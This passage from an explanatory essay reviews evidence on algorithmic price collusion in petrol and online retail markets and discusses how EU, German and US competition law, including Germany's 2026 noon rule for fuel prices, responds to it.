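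Markets with two programs were always more collusive than two-seller markets that included people. When one person faced one program, prices were similar to those in a market with two people. With three sellers, a single program made the market more competitive than an all-human one. As more sellers used programs, prices could rise again and even exceed those in all-human markets, especially when the people had little experience.

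The two-seller result is very close to what happened at the filling stations, where margins didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose when two did. Werner notes the similarity himself. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, the similarity strengthens the case that software caused the increase in the petrol market. But it doesn't show that the stations' software worked like Werner's, and his sellers had only six prices to choose from.

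In markets with three sellers, a single program increased collusion in Normann and Sternberg's experiment but reduced it in Werner's, probably because the programs were different. Normann and Sternberg wrote theirs to cooperate with anyone who cooperated. Werner's had learned only against other programs, and the most successful ones kept a strategy that had worked and switched after a bad result. People responded to them in very different ways. Simulations in which trained programs met new rivals showed a similar weakness.

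### Online retail

Evidence from online markets, which often have many more sellers than a small town has petrol stations, is mixed. *Algorithms in the Marketplace* (Philip Hanspach, Geza Sapi and Marcel Wieting, 2024) examines automated pricing on Bol.com, a Dutch and Belgian shopping platform. *They Are Among Us* (Fourberg, Marques Magalhaes and Wiewiorra, 2022) summarises an earlier version by Wieting and Sapi, in which prices rose when pricing programs competed with each other and the number of sellers was moderate. With enough sellers, the software was unprofitable for some firms, and there were signs that it could increase competition.

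Fourberg and colleagues collected hourly prices for 236 allergy medicines and painkillers from 39 German online retailers between August and November 2022. Retailers with more advanced pricing technology generally charged less. They also added a larger premium for allergy medicines, whose buyers seem to be less sensitive to price. Retailers may therefore be using the same software both to undercut rivals and to take advantage of customers who are unlikely to switch.

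These lower prices are consistent with the petrol study, because the two studies make different comparisons. Fourberg and colleagues compared retailers with better and worse technology in the same market, while Assad and colleagues compared markets with and without software. A fast retailer can be cheaper than a slow one even if both charge more than they would without software. The slow retailer knows that its rival will quickly undercut any price it sets, so it gains little by cutting its price. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have modelled competition between pricing algorithms and shown that prices can rise in this way without collusion.

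Many online merchants choose a pricing strategy from a menu in a repricing tool instead of writing or training their own program. In the experiment that Adrian Hillenbrand discussed on the ZEW podcast, small features of the tool's interface, including warnings, preset strategies and AI recommendations, influenced that choice and could lead to higher prices. Prices rose particularly sharply when users could adopt a cooperative strategy with one click. This is not algorithmic collusion in the narrow sense, because a person chooses the strategy. But two merchants could still end up with high prices without any contact if each independently chose the cooperative strategy.

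## Haucap's judgment of the risk and his proposals for enforcement and liability

How strongly the law should respond to algorithmic collusion depends on how likely it is, how much it costs buyers, and what buyers would lose if firms used less pricing software. The title and references of *Mögliche Wohlfahrtswirkungen eines Einsatzes von Algorithmen* do not show how likely or harmful Haucap thinks algorithmic collusion is, or how he weighs it against the gains from pricing software.

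His titles also don't show whether he changed his mind. "The secret cartels on the net" (2018) sounds more alarming than "Possible welfare effects" (2021), but the first is a headline in a business weekly and the second comes from an academic volume.

His other policy work is mostly about different problems. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2017), a foundation that promotes market economics, published a study he co-wrote on whether the digital economy needs new bans on discrimination. One chapter heading describes differentiation as part of the competitive process, and a later part deals with personalised prices, but the contents list has no part on collusion.

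Haucap also lists himself as a co-author of the Monopolies Commission's 2010 report on breaking up companies under cartel law, a 2018 book on modernising the rules against abuse of market power, and a 2021 expert report on the EU's Digital Markets Act. These works mainly concern single powerful firms, whereas algorithmic collusion involves several firms, none of which has to be dominant. They are therefore a poor guide to whether he would support a new ban on algorithmic collusion, holding firms liable for what their programs do, or requiring firms to monitor or test those programs. His publication list has no separate work on any of these measures, or on using market inquiries or merger control against algorithmic collusion.

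### How Article 101 applies to pricing software

Wiese and Urban explain the cartel prohibition through the requirement of independence, under which competitors must decide for themselves how to act on the market. The EU's Court of Justice has long allowed a firm to adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or what it expects them to do.

The easiest case is software that carries out a cartel people have already agreed on. In 2016 the British competition authority fined Trod, an online seller of posters and frames, £163,371. Trod and its rival GB eye had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and used repricing software to keep to the agreement. GB eye reported the cartel and escaped a fine. The authority applied British law, which then closely followed Article 101. Under both, the agreement itself is the infringement, so an authority does not have to show that it raised prices.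 If the owners of the two filling stations agree on €1.70 and then instruct their programs to hold that price, they have broken the law before the programs change any prices.

A shared supplier makes the case harder, because the rivals may never talk to each other. The Court of Justice dealt with this in its 2016 *Eturas* judgment. Several Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through the same online booking system. The system's operator sent them a message saying it would cap online discounts at 3%, then changed the software to do so. An agency could still offer a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps.

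The Court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about the cap. If an agency did know, the authority could presume that it had taken part in a concerted practice, even if it had never contacted another agency. The agency could rebut this by showing, for example, that it had publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities, or regularly given larger discounts.

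A software company that knowingly coordinates its customers' prices may also be liable. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court confirmed that a consultancy that had helped to organise cartels could be fined even though it did not sell the products concerned.

The customers' knowledge also matters when there is no message. Suppose two filling stations buy the same program, which uses only the prices posted at the roadside, and neither owner knows that the other is a customer. It is hard to find any contact between the owners. If instead each owner sends the supplier confidential sales figures and planned prices, and both understand that the supplier uses them to set the other's price, they are exchanging sensitive information through a third party. The case for a concerted practice is then much stronger, even though the posted prices could look the same in both situations.

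Article 101 is hard to apply when each firm runs its own self-learning program and the programs settle on high prices without any contact. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if coordination is the sole plausible explanation. Here, another plausible explanation is that each program adapted to the market on its own. Even if an authority showed that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, as those in the best-known simulation did, it would still lack evidence of contact between the firms.

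Holding firms responsible for their algorithms does not solve this. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors already treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee working under the firm's control, so a firm cannot escape liability by blaming the software. But an employee may legally watch a rival's price sign and follow it, and holding the firm responsible for an algorithm that does the same does not make that conduct illegal.

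Other parts of EU law help only a little. Article 102 forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together if they behave as one on the market. But an authority must also prove an abuse, and it is difficult to show that a price is illegally high. Merger control is more useful because the Commission can block a merger that would make tacit collusion significantly easier. It could consider pricing software when, for example, a merger would reduce the number of sellers from three to two. But merger control does not apply to firms that adopt the software without merging.

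### Whether the law should go further

One option is to leave the law as it is. In *Algorithms and Competition*, Germany's Bundeskartellamt and France's Autorité de la concurrence (2019) considered the existing rules sufficient for the concerns they had seen so far, and thought that authorities should build up their technical expertise. They distinguished software that supports a conventional cartel, coordination through a third party, and the parallel use of separate algorithms.

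This was a sensible position in 2019. The known cases involved people who had agreed on something or a supplier who connected them, and a new prohibition might have discouraged useful software to prevent a harm that researchers had seen only in simulations. The argument is weaker now that there is evidence of higher margins at German filling stations, although that evidence does not prove collusion. If the stations' programs each learned to collude independently, waiting for a case that fits the existing rules would leave drivers paying the higher prices indefinitely.

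Andreas Heinemann, the Zurich law professor who spoke on the cartel prohibition at the 2020 conference, would make firms more responsible for what their programs do together. In *Algorithmen als Anlass für einen neuen Absprachebegriff?* ("algorithms as a reason for a new concept of agreement?"), he points out that the traditional definition of an agreement as a "meeting of the minds" does not suit machines. He considers a "meeting of the codes" instead, and argues that firms must stop coordination between their pricing systems.

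This approach is attractive because the firm can see its own software, margins and settings, while an outside authority sees little more than prices. It would also stop a firm from profiting from collusion it had noticed but not arranged. But it is hard to decide what the firm should have noticed. A filling station whose margin rises by two cents after it installs a pricing program may be colluding, or it may have better forecasts of demand. Its owner can't see the rival's program and may not know that the rival has one. If the owner does discover coordination, the law still has to define what counts as stepping in. An order to undercut the rival would come close to setting prices, while an order to change how the program reacts to rivals would be more practical.

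A more ambitious approach is to ban particular kinds of program and test for them, possibly before firms are allowed to use them. The American economist Joseph Harrington has proposed a ban on algorithms that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. Investigators could feed a program different rival prices and record how it responds. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Doerr 2025), a legal dissertation from Haucap's university, discusses at length how European law might prohibit such collusion and how authorities could enforce the ban.

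Testing would remove one of the oldest objections to punishing tacit collusion, that a court cannot look into a manager's mind or order a manager to ignore a rival. An authority can run a program thousands of times and order a firm to change it. Suppose one of the two filling stations charging €1.70 cuts its price to €1.69. If the other's program responds with €1.68, that is ordinary competition. If the program drops to €1.61 for a day and then returns to €1.70, that looks much more like punishment.

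But a program that matches €1.69 within minutes would probably pass this test, although it also removes the reward for cutting the price. Banning that response would mean banning price matching, which often benefits buyers. Tests before use can also mislead, because a self-learning program changes afterwards and, as the simulations with new rivals showed, its behaviour depends on the rivals it meets. A program could fail in the laboratory and be harmless in the market, or the other way round. Testing is more convincing as a way to investigate a suspicious market than as a requirement for every seller.

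Since November 2023, section 32f of the German competition act has allowed the Bundeskartellamt to impose remedies after a sector inquiry without proving that firms were in contact or broke any law. It must first find a significant and continuing disruption of competition that its other powers seem insufficient to end. The act lists uniform or coordinated behaviour among the possible causes of a disruption, which makes the section relevant to algorithmic collusion. The authority could require changes to contracts or data access, and could forbid firms to disclose information that encourages parallel behaviour. In extreme cases, it can order a dominant firm to sell part of its business.

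This suits a market like petrol, where researchers can show that margins rose in certain places but not what the programs had learned. The main drawback is time, because a disruption normally has to have lasted or recurred over three years, with no sign that it will probably end within the next two. The act then sets a target of 18 months for the inquiry and another 18 months for the decision. Because there is no infringement, there is no fine for the earlier period, and section 32f gives drivers no basis for claiming their money back. A ban on disclosing prices would also be awkward for filling stations, because the same act requires them to report their prices.

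In March 2025 the Bundeskartellamt opened its first proceeding under section 32f, on fuel wholesale. The proceeding concerns the price information that specialist services publish and traders use in their contracts, not the software at filling stations. It will still be a useful test of whether the authority can deal with a source of parallel pricing without proof of a cartel.

Section 32f seems the best of these options to start with for self-learning programs, with testing as part of the inquiry. A general duty to monitor would reach more markets, but it needs a clearer account of what firms must look for. Without one, careful firms would face costs while careless firms could plausibly claim that they had noticed nothing.

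### New American rules on shared software

The United States has moved fastest on shared suppliers of pricing software, mainly because of rents. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data and that it used this data to recommend prices to all of them.

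In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data when its software calculates a rent. It could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old. It would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing users, and accept a monitor. These terms are much more precise than an order to "compete". Landlords could still use software and respond to public rents, but the software could no longer use the current confidential information that makes a common supplier different from a well-informed rival.

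A federal appeals court drew a similar distinction in August 2025. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests had sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed the same pricing software. The court held that the separate licences did not restrain trade under the main American cartel statute. On appeal, the guests no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the case did not depend on the software pooling the hotels' confidential data. Using the same software is therefore not enough by itself to establish a violation.

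State legislators have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing anyone into adopting its recommended price. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms. New York's law, in force since December 2025, is stricter but covers only rented homes. It applies to landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that combines data from several owners to recommend prices.

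Senator Amy Klobuchar and colleagues reintroduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in Congress in January 2025. It would apply across the economy and restrict pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. All these measures leave a large gap where each firm trains its own program on public prices. That gap matters particularly in Germany, where every filling station's prices are public by law.

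### Germany's noon rule for petrol prices

Germany has meanwhile restricted petrol prices directly. Since 1 April 2026, filling stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Economics minister Katherina Reiche announced the rule, modelled on one that Austria had used since 2011, after the war with Iran pushed fuel above €2 a litre in March 2026. Haucap advises Reiche, but that does not mean he recommended the rule.

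His warning to the Bundestag that year about Austria's newer plan to allow three price increases a week suggests the opposite. The warning applies less strongly to the German rule, which allows seven, but the reasoning is similar. The German rule lets every station raise its price at the same time, noon. A station that then cuts its price too far cannot raise it again until the next day, so it has a reason to cut cautiously. The rule also does not slow a pricing program's response to a rival's cut.

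In *High Noon*, a paper in a series that Haucap edits, Gregor (2026) compared prices on the first day of the rule with those on the day before. The number of petrol price changes per station fell from about 20 to between six and seven. Between noon and 3 p.m., petrol cost an average of €2.22 a litre, six cents more than a day earlier. Prices then fell, and from 9 p.m. they were two cents lower than the night before. Over the period from noon to midnight, petrol cost about two cents more than the day before, and diesel less than one cent more.

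Gregor warns that the rule could help stations align their prices without an explicit agreement. His figures are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it, because he compares only two days and does not adjust for changes in wholesale prices. Petrol was also four to five cents more expensive between midnight and 6 a.m. on the first day, before the rule allowed the first noon increase. Stations may have raised prices late the previous evening because they knew the rule was coming.

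Later reports on the rule are also discouraging. In June 2026, Tageblatt's *ADAC* (2026) reported the motoring club's finding that the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices had never been so large. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the government's first evaluation found that prices were steadier over the day but fuel had probably not become cheaper. Both findings can be true if prices change less often but jump further at noon. A larger gap can also help drivers who know when to fill up, as Haucap's study of the transparency unit found, so the average price drivers pay would be a better test than the average posted price.

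Enforcement has at least been simpler than in a cartel case, since the authorities can see from the reported prices when a station has raised them. By July they had penalised hundreds of stations, according to Tageblatt's *Hunderte Tankstellen wegen Preisverstößen bestraft* (2026). But prices had still not fallen by September, as ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) noted, and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, began considering whether to abolish the rule. *ROUNDUP 2* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, described growing opposition, led by Schleswig-Holstein.
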